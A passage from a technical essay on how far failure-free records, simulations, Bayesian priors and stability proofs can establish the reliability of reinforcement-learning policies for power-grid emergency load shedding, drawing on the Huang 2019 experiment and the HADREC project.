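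The assumed rate of one severe event a year is probably too high for many grids. *Under Frequency Load Shedding*, from the Australian market and system operator AEMO, describes Western Australia's load-shedding relays as a defence against several unlikely failures at once, and says they operate only in rare events. AEMO must investigate any incident there that seriously endangers the grid, and its *Power System Incident Reports* includes a load-shedding report for 10 January 2020 and shorter notes on disturbances in 2013 and 2014. If a grid has a severe event every five years, every period in the table becomes five times longer.

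The count also depends on what qualifies as a demand. *Under Frequency Load Shedding RETIRED* describes a discontinued measure from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. Between 2003 and 2012, single activations of under-frequency load shedding disconnected from 24 MW to 17,644 MW, and NERC was considering a minimum size for an event to count. Counting small events would shorten the wait for enough data, but shedding 24 MW hardly tests a policy meant to coordinate a whole region.

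One disturbance can also be mistaken for several independent demands on a policy. On 25 August 2018, the links from Queensland and South Australia to the rest of the eastern Australian grid tripped at about the same time, and both states ran as separate islands. According to WattClarity's *Automatic Under Frequency Load Shedding (AUFLS)*, this separation contributed to more than 1,000 MW of load shedding in New South Wales and Victoria. A policy running in all three areas would have faced three frequency problems with a common cause, so counting three independent successes would overstate the evidence.

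In the Western Australian event of January 2020, several generators tripped or reduced their output one after another. AEMO found that load shedding worked as designed and still had stages in reserve. It happened at night, so rooftop solar played no part, and inertia was relatively high. If a learned policy had handled the event, that would count as one success, under conditions quite unlike a sunny noon with low inertia.

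Quiet periods provide evidence about another kind of misoperation, shedding load when nothing is wrong. This evidence grows with every hour of operation, and T years without a false action limit the rate of false actions to about 3/T per year. One year without a false action on thirty grids, even in shadow operation, could show that a policy acts falsely less than about once per decade on each, but it would provide no evidence about how the policy performs during a collapse.

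### When successes come in clusters

Pooling all events into one record gives a bound on the average failure probability over the mix of events that occurred. A policy that always fails in cascades driven by high voltage but succeeds in all other events would have no recorded failures until the first such cascade. The bound would be correct for the past mix but of little use to an operator facing another cascade like the Iberian one.

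Salako and Zhao study a related problem with a model in which the outcome of one test affects the next. Let x be the overall failure probability and λ the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. The chance of passing n tests is then

(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

With x = 1% and λ = 90%, it takes about 2,960 failure-free demands to bring this chance down to 5%, ten times as many as with independent tests. When λ is 100%, the chance stays at 99%, so further successes add no confidence.

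A grid resets only partly between emergencies. Its frequency returns to normal within hours, but the settings of its solar plants and the location of its generators stay much the same from one event to the next. This weakens the argument assessors often make for treating emergencies as independent, which is that they are rare and that the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. If the lasting conditions happen to suit the policy for a decade, its successes may all come from easy cases.

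Salako and Zhao also calculated how confidence changes for an assessor who gives a 5% probability to such clustering and takes the most pessimistic view consistent with that belief. As perfect results accumulate, confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. A very long perfect record could come from a reliable system, but it could also come from tests that are too easy or a scoring method that misses failures. The assessor has to rule out easy tests and faulty scoring by other means.

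### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem long before learned grid control existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

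Reliability growth modelling is a shortcut in which testers fix each bug as it appears, record how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. For six experimental programs, extending the trend gave estimates of 45,000 to 680,000 years of testing to find the last bug that had to be removed.

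Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with each observation. For an observer with no initial opinion, the probability that a system with t₀ of failure-free operation will survive a further t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

By this formula, an emergency policy that has run for ten years without failing has an even chance of failing within the next ten. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers can often show that a mechanical part is reliable by testing it under a heavier load than it will ever carry. This doesn't work for software, which fails on particular combinations of inputs that need not be extreme, so a policy may handle the loss of 3 GW and still mishandle the loss of 1 GW.

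Emergency control has an advantage over flight control because an emergency policy faces a severe event only occasionally, while flight software takes in new inputs ten or more times a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could show that a system with one input a month meets even the aircraft requirement, if each test took a tenth of a second. They set such cases aside because few real-time systems are that slow. A grid simulator running no faster than real time could complete 2,995 trials of 30 seconds each in about 25 hours.

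In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their paper after two decades and explained that when tests become easy to run, the difficulty moves to the test harness, which supplies the inputs, and the test oracle, which decides whether each result is correct. In emergency control, the simulator does most of both jobs. After 2,995 clean trials, an engineer can conclude that the policy fails less than 0.1% of the time in the simulator. How far this applies to the grid depends on how well the simulator represents, for instance, the solar panels in Spain that nobody could observe.

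Other writers have credited them with setting a fixed limit, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 per demand. They deny this, saying that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

### What prior evidence can add

An assessor usually starts with some opinion of a policy, since it may have passed simulations and a simple backup may limit the damage it can do. It is hard to give such evidence some weight without letting it decide the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below an engineering goal. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the policy's reliability after the tests.

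For a record without failures, the theorem of Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, reduces to

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the goal for an emergency policy is a failure probability of 0.01% (ε), and an operator wants 95% confidence that the probability is below a looser bound of 1% (p). If the operator starts with 90% confidence that the policy meets the goal (θ), 76 tests without a failure are enough. With 50% prior confidence the number is 296, about the same as with no prior belief, and with 10% it rises to 517. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues found that strong prior belief cut the required distance without a fatality from 275 million miles to 69 million, while weak belief raised it to 476 million.

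Thirty grids could collect 76 demands in two and a half years, but the saving depends on the 90% being justified. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest basing this figure on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. An operator installing one of the first learned emergency policies would have no such systems to count. The two papers therefore draw this confidence mainly from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Even then, this form of prior belief cannot support a bound tighter than the goal, however many demands the policy handles without failure.

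### Why retraining resets the record

All these counts assume that the policy stays the same. But its developers would want to retrain it after a failure, and they would have to retrain it from time to time anyway because the grid changes.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why a repair to conventional software requires so much evidence. A bad fix can introduce a new fault that is arbitrarily worse than the old one, and the only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. An engineer who replaces a weak part in a machine can argue that the rest is unchanged, but retraining a neural network can alter its response to any input, including those it used to handle well. Zhao, Salako and colleagues therefore treat thorough retraining of a component as a change in the failure rate, comparable to moving a vehicle to another country.

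If the 30 grids retrained their shared policy every year, each version would face at most about 30 demands. The lowest upper bound they could establish on its failure probability would be 9.5%, however many years they continued. If they froze the policy instead, demands would accumulate, but the early ones would come from grids that had since changed.

Some of the old evidence can carry over. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version fails less than 1% of the time, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the new version also meets the 1% bound, even before it has faced any demands. The 90% is the harder figure to justify. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about a development method, the expected probability of success on the next attempt after n successes in n attempts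 is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight retrainings, all harmless, would give the required 90%. But to know that they were harmless, an operator would need a long record for each of the eight versions.

### Searching for rare failures

Plain random simulation wastes most of its runs on events that the policy handles easily. Researchers have several ways to concentrate on the difficult ones. In importance sampling, the simulator draws events from a distribution Q that favours difficult cases, and the analyst corrects for this by weighting each failure:

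estimated failure probability = average of [P(event)/Q(event)] over all runs, counting successes as zero

Let P be the distribution of events on the real grid and Q the distribution used to sample test events. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) lists two related methods. The cross-entropy method learns a good Q from earlier runs, and multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a chain of more likely steps. The paper's own program, DiSE, proves what it can about whole regions of inputs and samples only in the rest. In tests with rare but concentrated failures, it needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

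All of these methods need P, the probability of each kind of event on the real grid. Suppose engineers assume that one severe event in 1,000 is a cascade driven by high voltage, and they make such cascades half of all simulated events. Each failure in a simulated cascade then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the policy fails in every cascade and handles everything else, its estimated failure probability is 0.1%. But if one severe event in 50 is actually such a cascade, the policy fails in 2% of severe events, twenty times the estimate. More simulations would not reveal the mistake, because every weight depends on the same assumed share.

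Ray and Thakkar define reliability only relative to a stated distribution of inputs. DiSE also assumes that the inputs vary independently, but voltages at neighbouring substations do not.

Rare-event methods are more convincing for finding faults. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a simulated car to brake before an obstacle on a road with a slippery patch. Over ten searches, random testing took an average of 30,298 trials to find a crash, about twice as many as the training took. Individual searches ranged from 518 to 131,188 trials. A network trained to predict failures from the later stages of training took 24 trials, and a statistical model of where failures occur took 6.

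Such a search could expose a dangerous response in an emergency policy before it is installed, but it gives no failure rate. Random testing gives a rate of roughly one crash in 30,000 trials, but only for cars whose speeds follow the bell curve the experimenters chose, with a mean of 35 miles per hour.

### The case for a lower bar

These numbers are discouraging for anyone who wants proof of high reliability, but an operator might reasonably ask for less. Ruling out a failure probability above 10% takes only 29 demands without a failure, and a policy with that record would be an improvement if the existing scheme fails more often than that. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. If a scheme is known to fail half the time, five demands without a failure would be enough to show that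 its replacement does better.

This argument is sound, and a group of cooperating grids could gather the evidence it requires. But it also requires a good estimate of how often the existing scheme fails, which is hard to get because of the same shortage of events. If a scheme has failed twice in ten demands, its true failure probability could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A policy that has handled 29 demands without failure would be better than the scheme if that probability were 56%, but not necessarily if it were 3%.

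The policy also has to be much more reliable than the test requires to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability is 5%, it has a 23% chance of getting through 29 demands without a failure, and at 1% it has a 75% chance. A single failure raises the number of demands required to 46. Someone also has to accept the risk while the demands accumulate. Littlewood and Strigini, in their later article, allow for less stringent requirements early in a system's life, provided that people decide openly what risk is acceptable and do not overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

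An operator could also keep the existing relays as a backup. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England took this approach with its protection system. Salako and Zhao report a target failure probability of one in 1,000 per demand for the software-based primary system and one in 10,000 for the hardwired secondary system. If both meet their targets and fail independently, they fail together once in ten million demands, a rate neither has to achieve alone.

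Littlewood and Strigini warn that it is often unreasonable to assume that systems fail independently. Even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Frequency relays could compensate for a learned policy that shed too little load after the loss of a power station, but in a cascade driven by high voltage, the relays would probably make the cascade worse.

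## What learned emergency controllers have shown in simulation

Severe events are too rare to test a policy on, so most of the evidence for learned emergency control comes from simulations. Later researchers have reused the software, reward or task from the load-shedding experiment that Huang and colleagues published in 2019.

### The 2019 load-shedding experiment

Huang and colleagues ran the experiment on a modified version of the IEEE 39-bus system, a small standard model of a grid. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. At buses 4, 7 and 18, half of the load consisted of air-conditioner motors that can stall, and the policy could shed load only at those three buses.

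Every tenth of a second, the policy received eight voltages and the share of load still connected at each of the three buses. It also received the same readings from the nine previous steps, which brings the total to 110 numbers. At each of the three buses it then either disconnected 20% of the original load or did nothing, so it had eight possible actions. The reward at each step was

r = 260 · ΣΔV − 150 · ΣΔP − 3 · u

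Here ΔV is a bus's shortfall from the recovery standard, written as a negative number, or zero if the bus meets the standard. ΔP is the load disconnected in that step, and u is a penalty for trying to shed load at a bus that has none left. If any bus was still below 95% of normal voltage more than four seconds after the fault ended, the step scored −1,000 instead.

The weights determine how much each kind of harm lowers the controller's score. A bus below the standard by 10% of normal voltage lowers the score by 26 points per step. If the unit of load is the customary 100 MW, disconnecting 40 MW lowers it by 60 points, once. Shedding that much is therefore worthwhile if it spares one bus a little over 0.2 seconds of such a sag. Huang and colleagues chose the weights by running random actions to learn the rough scale of each term, training policies with several randomly picked combinations,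 and keeping the combination that performed best.

In each training trial, the simulator applied a short circuit at bus 4, 15 or 21 for 0.05 or 0.08 seconds, or none, so that some trials required no action. Training ran for 1.2 million steps and took 21 hours on one workstation.

Huang and colleagues built 960 test scenarios by combining four load levels between 80% and 120% of the original, 30 fault locations, four fault durations from 0.02 to 0.1 seconds, and two motor settings. The comparisons cover the 462 scenarios in which the voltage would have recovered too slowly without load shedding.

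| Rival method | Scenarios | Share in which the policy had the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| Under-voltage relays | 462 | 92.22% |
| Model predictive control, motors as in training | 229 | 57.22% |
| Model predictive control, two motor settings raised by 10% | 233 | 90.56% |

The raised settings represent an error in the model. Model predictive control computes its actions from that model, so the error degraded its performance more than the trained policy's.

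Huang and colleagues describe one scenario in detail, a 0.1-second fault at bus 3 with load at 120% and the raised motor settings. The policy scored −1,272, model predictive control −1,548 and the relays −3,779. The policy shed 120 MW less than the relays at bus 4 and about 15 MW less at bus 18. The voltage recovered within the standard under the policy, but under the relays it was still too low three seconds after the fault, so they kept shedding load. *AI Ups Response Time when the Grid Goes Down* (2019), a news article from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where most of the team worked, reports a 20% to 65% reduction in affected customers in the test environment.

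### What a higher reward shows

The policy scored higher than the relays in 92.22% of 462 scenarios, or about 426, and did not in the other 36 or so, which Huang and colleagues do not discuss. In some of these, the policy may have shed slightly more load than necessary, while in others it may have left the voltage low and repeatedly incurred the 1,000-point penalty. An operator would regard the first as a minor inefficiency and the second as a failure of the emergency scheme, but both count as a lower reward.

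Some of the 426 wins may also have missed the recovery standard. In the detailed example, a policy that missed it and scored −2,500 would still have beaten the relays by more than 1,000 points. A policy's total score doesn't show whether it met the standard either. The run that scored −1,272 did, but a run with one failure penalty in a milder event could have scored higher. Huang and colleagues do not report how many scenarios ended without voltage recovery, so the failure rate can't be calculated from their results.

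The comparisons also leave out the 498 scenarios in which the voltage would have recovered on its own, where any load shedding would have been a misoperation. Most disturbances on a real grid need no load shedding, so operators would want to know how often the policy sheds load unnecessarily.

The 92.22% figure is also not a forecast for real events, because the scenarios cover every combination of the chosen values equally, while some combinations are much more common on a real grid. Each scenario has a single short circuit, and none starts with the loss of a power station or a chain of disconnections like the one in Spain.

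Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021) counted outright failures on a similar task in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A test counted as a success only if the voltages met the recovery standard. On a small grid with four generators, their policy succeeded in 98.40% of 2,000 tests. On a 68-bus grid it succeeded in 89.15%, with 217 failures, although the tests drew their load levels from the same range as the training. The policy also kept more load connected than relays did, with 93.8% of the controllable load on the larger grid against 85.6% for relays.

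The relays in this study met the standard in 0.75% of tests on the small grid and in none on the larger one, largely because they act only after the voltage has fallen below the standard's recovery curve. By the time they shed load, they have usually failed the test already. Under either the relays or the policy, the voltage can miss the curve without a blackout. The count of 217 failures is therefore more informative than a reward difference, but it doesn't show how many would have ended in collapse.

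### Whether an operator could check the action

Huang and colleagues report average computation times of 0.13 seconds for the policy and 23.73 seconds for model predictive control. They argue that 0.13 seconds is fast enough for real-time use and leaves operators time to verify the actions when necessary.

The 0.13 seconds probably covers a whole eight-second event, in which the policy makes 80 decisions. Huang's 2022 lecture slides support this reading, since they give 0.7 seconds for "80 control intervals" on a larger grid. Each decision in the 2019 experiment would then take under two milliseconds. Nearly all of the tenth of a second before the next decision would remain, but that is too short for a person to read an action, let alone judge it.

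An operator cannot approve the policy's plan for the entire event at the start, because the policy does not have one. Each decision depends on the voltages that followed the one before. To get a plan to approve, someone would first have to simulate the event to its end, using a model of the grid and a correct guess at what had just happened. The recovery standard in the experiment requires 80% of normal voltage within a third of a second, and an operator who took two seconds to approve the first action would miss three of the standard's deadlines.

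Operator approval makes more sense in a slower emergency, such as the 11-minute cascade in the US Southwest in 2011. PNNL's 2019 article describes the algorithm as decision support for control room operators, and a tool that proposes an action within a second could help them in such an emergency. In the experiment, however, the policy acted on its own ten times a second.

### The dynamic brake

Huang and colleagues' results for the dynamic brake are easier to interpret because the researchers report whether the generators stayed in step. They trained this policy on faults at a single bus that lasted between 0.581 and 0.585 seconds. The longest fault the grid can withstand is 0.583 seconds.

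Under the policy, the generators stayed in step in all 220 test scenarios, which had different loads, different flows between the two halves of the grid, and faults at any of ten buses lasting from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds. The policy also left the brake off before the fault, however long that period lasted. With random errors of about 1% added to the measurements, it still scored higher in every scenario than an older learning method that stores its estimates in a table.

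The formula for a clean record would put the failure probability below 1.4% after 220 successes, within this simulator and this mix of scenarios. But many of the 220 faults were probably too short to need the brake. If the limit were 0.583 seconds everywhere and the durations were evenly spread, only about 64 faults would have caused a loss of synchronism without the brake, which would raise the bound to 4.6%. The real limit changes with the fault's location and the load, so the count could be higher or lower than 64.

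### HADREC: larger grids and a utility's data

Between August 2019 and November 2022, the US Department of Energy funded HADREC, a project to bring this approach to the scale of a real grid. PNNL led it, with Google, the utility PacifiCorp and the software company V&R Energy as partners. The final report is PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023).

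The team needed a training method that could use many processors at once, so it chose augmented random search. This method makes many copies of a neural network, each with small random changes, runs them in the simulator, and moves the original towards the changes that scored well. Because the copies are independent, a large computer can simulate them in parallel.

The largest published set of tests used an artificial grid of about 2,000 buses modelled on Texas. According to Huang's slides from 2023, the policy received 726 voltages and 258 load readings and could shed load at 258 buses. It trained on 14,000 scenarios for about two days. The 56,000 test scenarios covered more fault locations and a wider range of fault durations than the training scenarios. The policy scored higher than the relays in 99.7% of them and shed 26% less load on average.

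This is much better than 92.22% on 39 buses, and with this many scenarios the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The policy still did not score higher in about 170 scenarios, and the published figure again compares rewards and does not count failures. The training and test scenarios also start from the same pool of 1,440 grid conditions, which cover two months, so the policy may not do well in a season with different loads and a different mix of generators.

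*Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*, a 2022 paper from the project, reports that existing learned policies performed poorly across a wide range of conditions and faults and could not adapt quickly to new ones. The team added a few inputs to the network that summarise the present state of the grid. When conditions change, a search adjusts these inputs and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. On a 300-bus test grid, this adaptation took 5.3 minutes, compared with 11.6 hours for full training.

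Adaptation makes the policy more useful but makes evidence about it harder to gather, because two versions with different extra inputs may respond differently to the same fault. Tests would therefore have to cover the range of inputs the search might choose, including those it would choose on an unusual day shortly before a disturbance.

PacifiCorp provided 30 planning models of the western North American grid, with data on how the equipment behaves during disturbances, and 1,008 snapshots from its control-room software. Each snapshot records the power flowing on each line at a given moment. These data let the team start its simulations from conditions that had occurred on a grid of about 20,000 buses. The grid's response to a fault still came from models, because the snapshots do not show it.

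HADREC also built a hybrid that switches automatically between the learned policy and rule-based control, with the aim of using the rules where they were more reliable. PNNL reports testing it on the Texas model with 110 grid conditions and 20 extreme faults, and later on the 20,000-bus grid. PNNL says the Texas test met the project's objectives, but gives no result for the larger grid. Its final report also doesn't give how often the hybrid switched, or how often it switched wrongly. These figures matter because the switch has to detect within a fraction of a second that the policy is about to do badly, and an event unlike those the policy was trained on may also be unlike those the switch was designed to handle.

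### How close HADREC came to live use

The final report's main result is an improvement of about 20% in response time and 70% in the amount of generation disconnected, compared with present industrial practice, using PacifiCorp's models and data. The 70% appears to rest on one simulated case, which the slides from 2023 label a case study. In Huang's slides, HADREC disconnected one 300 MW generator, while out-of-step protection, which disconnects generators that are losing synchronism, disconnected eight totaling 1 GW. The case shows that the policy can do what a good emergency scheme should, disconnecting one generator early to keep seven others running, but one case cannot show how often it would do so.

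PNNL's *Industry Collaboration Powers New Generation of Grid Emergency Control Technology* (2021) had earlier reported initial results pointing to a larger improvement, a 60-fold cut in reaction time. That figure and the 20% probably have different baselines. The 60-fold cut fits the final report's description of moving from minutes to seconds, which is a comparison with people, whereas the 20% compares HADREC with an automatic scheme that is already fast.

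The 2021 article also said that the technology would be ready for integration with a real production system by the end of the project. The team did connect its software to a commercial tool from V&R Energy that estimates the state of a grid from measurements. In the demonstration, a simulator sent the tool measurements ten times a second, including noise and bad data. The tool detected a fault on the PacifiCorp model and displayed an alarm. This tested whether the programs work together.

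PNNL released the code, but the final report describes no trial on live measurements, even in shadow operation, and lists no follow-on funding. In the 2023 slides, Huang lists trust as future work. He wants a policy to recognise its own limits and alert operators in advance. Three years later, PNNL (2026) was launching a test bed that it hoped would make utilities more confident about using AI in their control rooms.

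### Storage controllers in 2026

Recent studies have also looked at batteries, which can respond to a disturbance without disconnecting customers. In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), each of the ten generators in the 39-bus model has a storage unit controlled by a small neural network. The storage absorbs or supplies power to bring the generator back to normal speed after a fault.

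Al-Refai and colleagues summarise two other 2026 studies from the same laboratory that trained networks to imitate a central controller, which receives measurements from the whole grid. In the first, the networks imitated the controller closely on stored data but could not stabilise the simulated grid when every generator relied on its own network. They succeeded only when the generators with the most inertia provided most of the control. In the second, the networks periodically shared what they had learned, which helped until too many generators took part. Small errors in imitation can build up once the networks' actions change the grid, so closely matching stored data is poor evidence of how a controller will perform in an emergency.

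Al-Refai and colleagues trained neural networks directly on whether the grid recovered. Each network receives the speed and angle of its own generator, its own previous command, and the speeds of the two generators most strongly connected to it. They trained the networks on five faults, then tested them on those five and three others, each with three delays before the fault ended. The grid recovered in all 24 trials, after 12 seconds on average. A central controller also succeeded every time but took 43 seconds and used 7 to 14 times as much power. A simpler controller that used only local measurements failed in every trial.

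The comparison is encouraging for controllers that need little communication, but only nine of the 24 trials involved new faults. Even if those nine were drawn at random from the faults a grid might have, nine successes would only rule out a failure probability above 28%. The criterion for recovery is also lenient, since all the generators only have to stay within 1% of normal frequency (0.6 Hz on a 60 Hz grid) for a fifth of a second.

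The simulator is much simpler than a real grid. It models generators with the swing equation and the lines between them with fixed values, so it has no relays that disconnect plants and no inverters, and it cannot reproduce a cascade driven by high voltage. The networks also use a list of neighbours that depends on which line the fault has removed, so a real grid would need a way to identify that line immediately. Al-Refai and colleagues leave corrupted measurements, communication delays and lost data to future work.

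*Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* (2022) showed on a standard test grid that small, deliberate changes to the measurements can stop learned load-shedding policies from restoring the grid, and proposed defences. The 2019 noise tests cannot reveal this weakness because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

### Errors that simulated tests miss

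All of these studies trained and tested their policies in simulators that rest on the same assumptions. Let J_S be a policy's average score in the simulator and J_G its average score on the real grid. Then

J_G = J_S + (J_G − J_S)

More simulated tests give a more precise value of J_S but no information about the term in brackets, which is the effect of the simulator's errors. HADREC's 56,000 test scenarios already give a precise J_S for the Texas model, and running 56 million in the same simulator would not reduce the uncertainty about the bracketed term.

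Training tends to widen the gap between simulated and real performance, because it selects policies that score well in the simulator, and some score well only because of the simulator's errors. Suppose 100 candidate policies would perform equally well on the real grid, and the simulator's errors randomly raise or lower each one's score, typically by about 10 points. On average, the highest-scoring candidate will look about 25 points better than it is. Retesting it in the same simulator will repeat the overestimate, because the errors have not changed.

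Huang and colleagues' reward adds to this problem because it gives no credit for voltage above the required level. A policy that learns to shed as little as possible while meeting the standard will keep voltage close to the limit, where a small error in the model can determine whether the standard is met. In the detailed example, model predictive control shed about 41 MW more than the policy and kept the voltage slightly higher. Huang and colleagues attribute the extra shedding to the wrong motor settings. It was unnecessary in their simulator, but it might have been a useful margin if real air conditioners stalled more easily than the simulated ones.

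The test with raised motor settings was meant to address modelling errors, and it shows that the policy tolerates one such error better than model predictive control does. But the error was mild. In the usual model of these motors, one setting is the voltage below which a motor stalls, so raising it makes stalling more likely. The other is how long the voltage must stay that low, so raising it makes stalling less likely. The two changes probably offset each other in part, since 229 of 480 scenarios needed load shedding with the original settings and 233 with the raised ones. A harder test would have moved the settings in opposite directions, or by more than 10%.

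Varying the settings also covers only errors that someone has thought of. The rewards in the load-shedding studies of 2019 and 2021 have no term for high voltage, and HADREC's slides show the 2019 reward. A policy trained on these rewards receives no penalty when the voltage rises too far. Adding such a penalty could teach the policy about an event like the one in Spain only if the simulator also included plants that disconnect at high voltage.

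Researchers could check a learned policy by training it in one simulator and testing it in another. The simulators for this exist, since Huang and colleagues used InterPSS, Zhang and colleagues used Power System Toolbox, and HADREC used GridPACK. The test would catch programming mistakes and differences in how the programs solve the equations, but not errors in assumptions they share, such as the same motor model or the same utility planning data.

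Huang and colleagues acknowledged "reality gaps" between models and real systems, a problem robotics researchers also face, and planned to adapt methods that one of them had helped develop for four-legged robots. A robotics team can run a policy on a walking robot, see where it falls, correct the simulator and try again, but grid engineers can't test a policy by letting a real grid fail.

Researchers can compare the simulator with recordings of past disturbances. They would start the simulation from a control-room snapshot taken just before a real fault, apply the same fault, and check whether the simulated voltages and frequencies follow the recorded ones. Huang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Al-Refai and colleagues do not report doing this, and none of HADREC's published milestones required it. PacifiCorp's snapshots would have provided the starting points, but the project would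 also have needed recordings of the faults that followed.

Huang's 2022 slides mention about 30 terabytes of measurements from 394 phasor measurement units, which PNNL held for a Department of Energy research programme. These data are anonymised, but an engineer comparing them with a model has to know which substation each instrument was in and what the grid around it looked like at the time. Utilities have this information for their own instruments, so they are better placed than outside researchers to make the comparison.

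A close match would support the model for that disturbance and for the actions the relays took that day. If the relays shed 300 MW and a learned policy would have shed 180 MW half a second earlier, the motors would have passed through voltages that are not in the recording. The engineer would then be relying on the model's equations for how motors behave at those voltages.

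## Proofs and safety filters in place of experience

A grid operator who cannot wait for hundreds of emergencies to test a policy, and who doubts the simulator, might instead ask for proof that the policy cannot bring the grid down. Researchers have tried to build safety limits into a policy's training, to prove that a grid controlled by a neural network stays stable, and to check each action before it takes effect. Nearly all the resulting guarantees depend on a model of the grid, and a severe cascade of failures soon makes that model wrong.

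### Safety limits in the reward

In the load-shedding reward of 2019, a saving in load can outweigh a sagging voltage. Researchers at PNNL then tried to turn the voltage recovery standard into a limit that the policy would not trade away. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, wrote the standard as a function f that is positive while every voltage is within its limits. From 1.5 seconds after the fault,

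f = 0.275² − (V − 1.225)²

where V is the voltage, as a share of normal, at the bus furthest from 1.225. The function is zero at 95% and 150% of normal voltage, positive between them and negative outside. Training maximises the expected reward on the condition that the expected value of f is at least zero.

An average can satisfy this condition while single events violate it. If the worst voltage settles at 100% of normal, f is 0.025, and if it stays at 70%, f is −0.2. A policy that achieves 100% in nine events out of ten and leaves the voltage at 70% in the tenth has an average f of 0.0025, which meets the condition. In practice, the program adds f to the reward with a weight that doubles after any round of training in which a run broke the limits and halves after a clean round. This rule reacts to single violations, but only in training runs. The upper limit of 150% is also too loose to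 matter. The voltage was about 9% above normal when the first Badajoz substation disconnected and peaked at 17% above normal at Khavda, so both would have counted as safe under f.

A year later, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, replaced the condition with a barrier function, a penalty that grows without limit as the voltage approaches its bound:

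R = r − c · B, where B = Σ 1/(V − Vmin)²

Here r is the same kind of reward as in 2019, c is a weight, and Vmin is the lowest permitted voltage, which rises after the fault from 70% to 80%, 90% and finally 95% of normal. When Vmin is 95%, a bus at 100% adds 400 to B, a bus at 96% adds 10,000, and a bus at 95.1% adds a million. A program that maximises R therefore learns to keep voltages well away from Vmin.

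Training with safety limits helped in simulation. Both papers used the 39-bus model and trained on nine cases, combining three fault locations with durations of 0, 0.15 and 0.28 seconds. After a 0.15-second fault at bus 4, three of the four monitored voltages missed the 90% deadline under a policy trained on the ordinary reward. The policies trained with safety limits met every deadline. They also did better than the ordinary policy after a fault at bus 7, which was not among the training cases.

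Vu and colleagues then made the stronger claim that voltages "will not violate the safety bounds almost surely". They reasoned that training raises the expected reward, so the expected reward cannot be minus infinity, and the penalty can therefore be infinite only with probability zero.

The last step does not follow, because a voltage can get past the limit without being close to it. Because of the square in B, the penalty is the same at equal distances above and below the limit. Half a second after the fault, the limit jumps from 80% to 90%. A bus at 85% adds 400 to B just before the jump and 400 just after it, although its voltage is now too low. Only the ordinary terms in r reflect the violation, and those are finite.

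A barrier that was infinite everywhere below the limit would fix this step. But the program estimates the expected reward by averaging simulated runs of nine cases, so a fault outside those cases doesn't affect the estimate, however large its penalty would be. The penalty also applies only to simulated voltages, so it doesn't account for the simulator's errors. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) proposes a learned frequency controller in which the penalty for exceeding line and voltage limits only shapes the training, and a separate safety layer enforces the limits in operation.

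### What a stability proof covers

A stability proof covers every state in a model, while simulation samples only a few. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of the system a number, like the height of a marble in a bowl. The number is zero at the normal operating point and positive everywhere else. If the controller makes it fall at every step, from any starting state, the system must return to that point.

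Suppose a frequency deviation x would grow by 2% per step without control, and a controller removes 10% of x at each step. The next deviation is 1.02x − 0.10x, or 0.92x. If x² is the Lyapunov function, it falls by about 15% at every step for any nonzero x, which proves that the controlled system is stable. But if the deviation on the real grid grows by 15% per step, the controller leaves 1.05x, and x² rises by about 10% at every step. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumed 2% growth.

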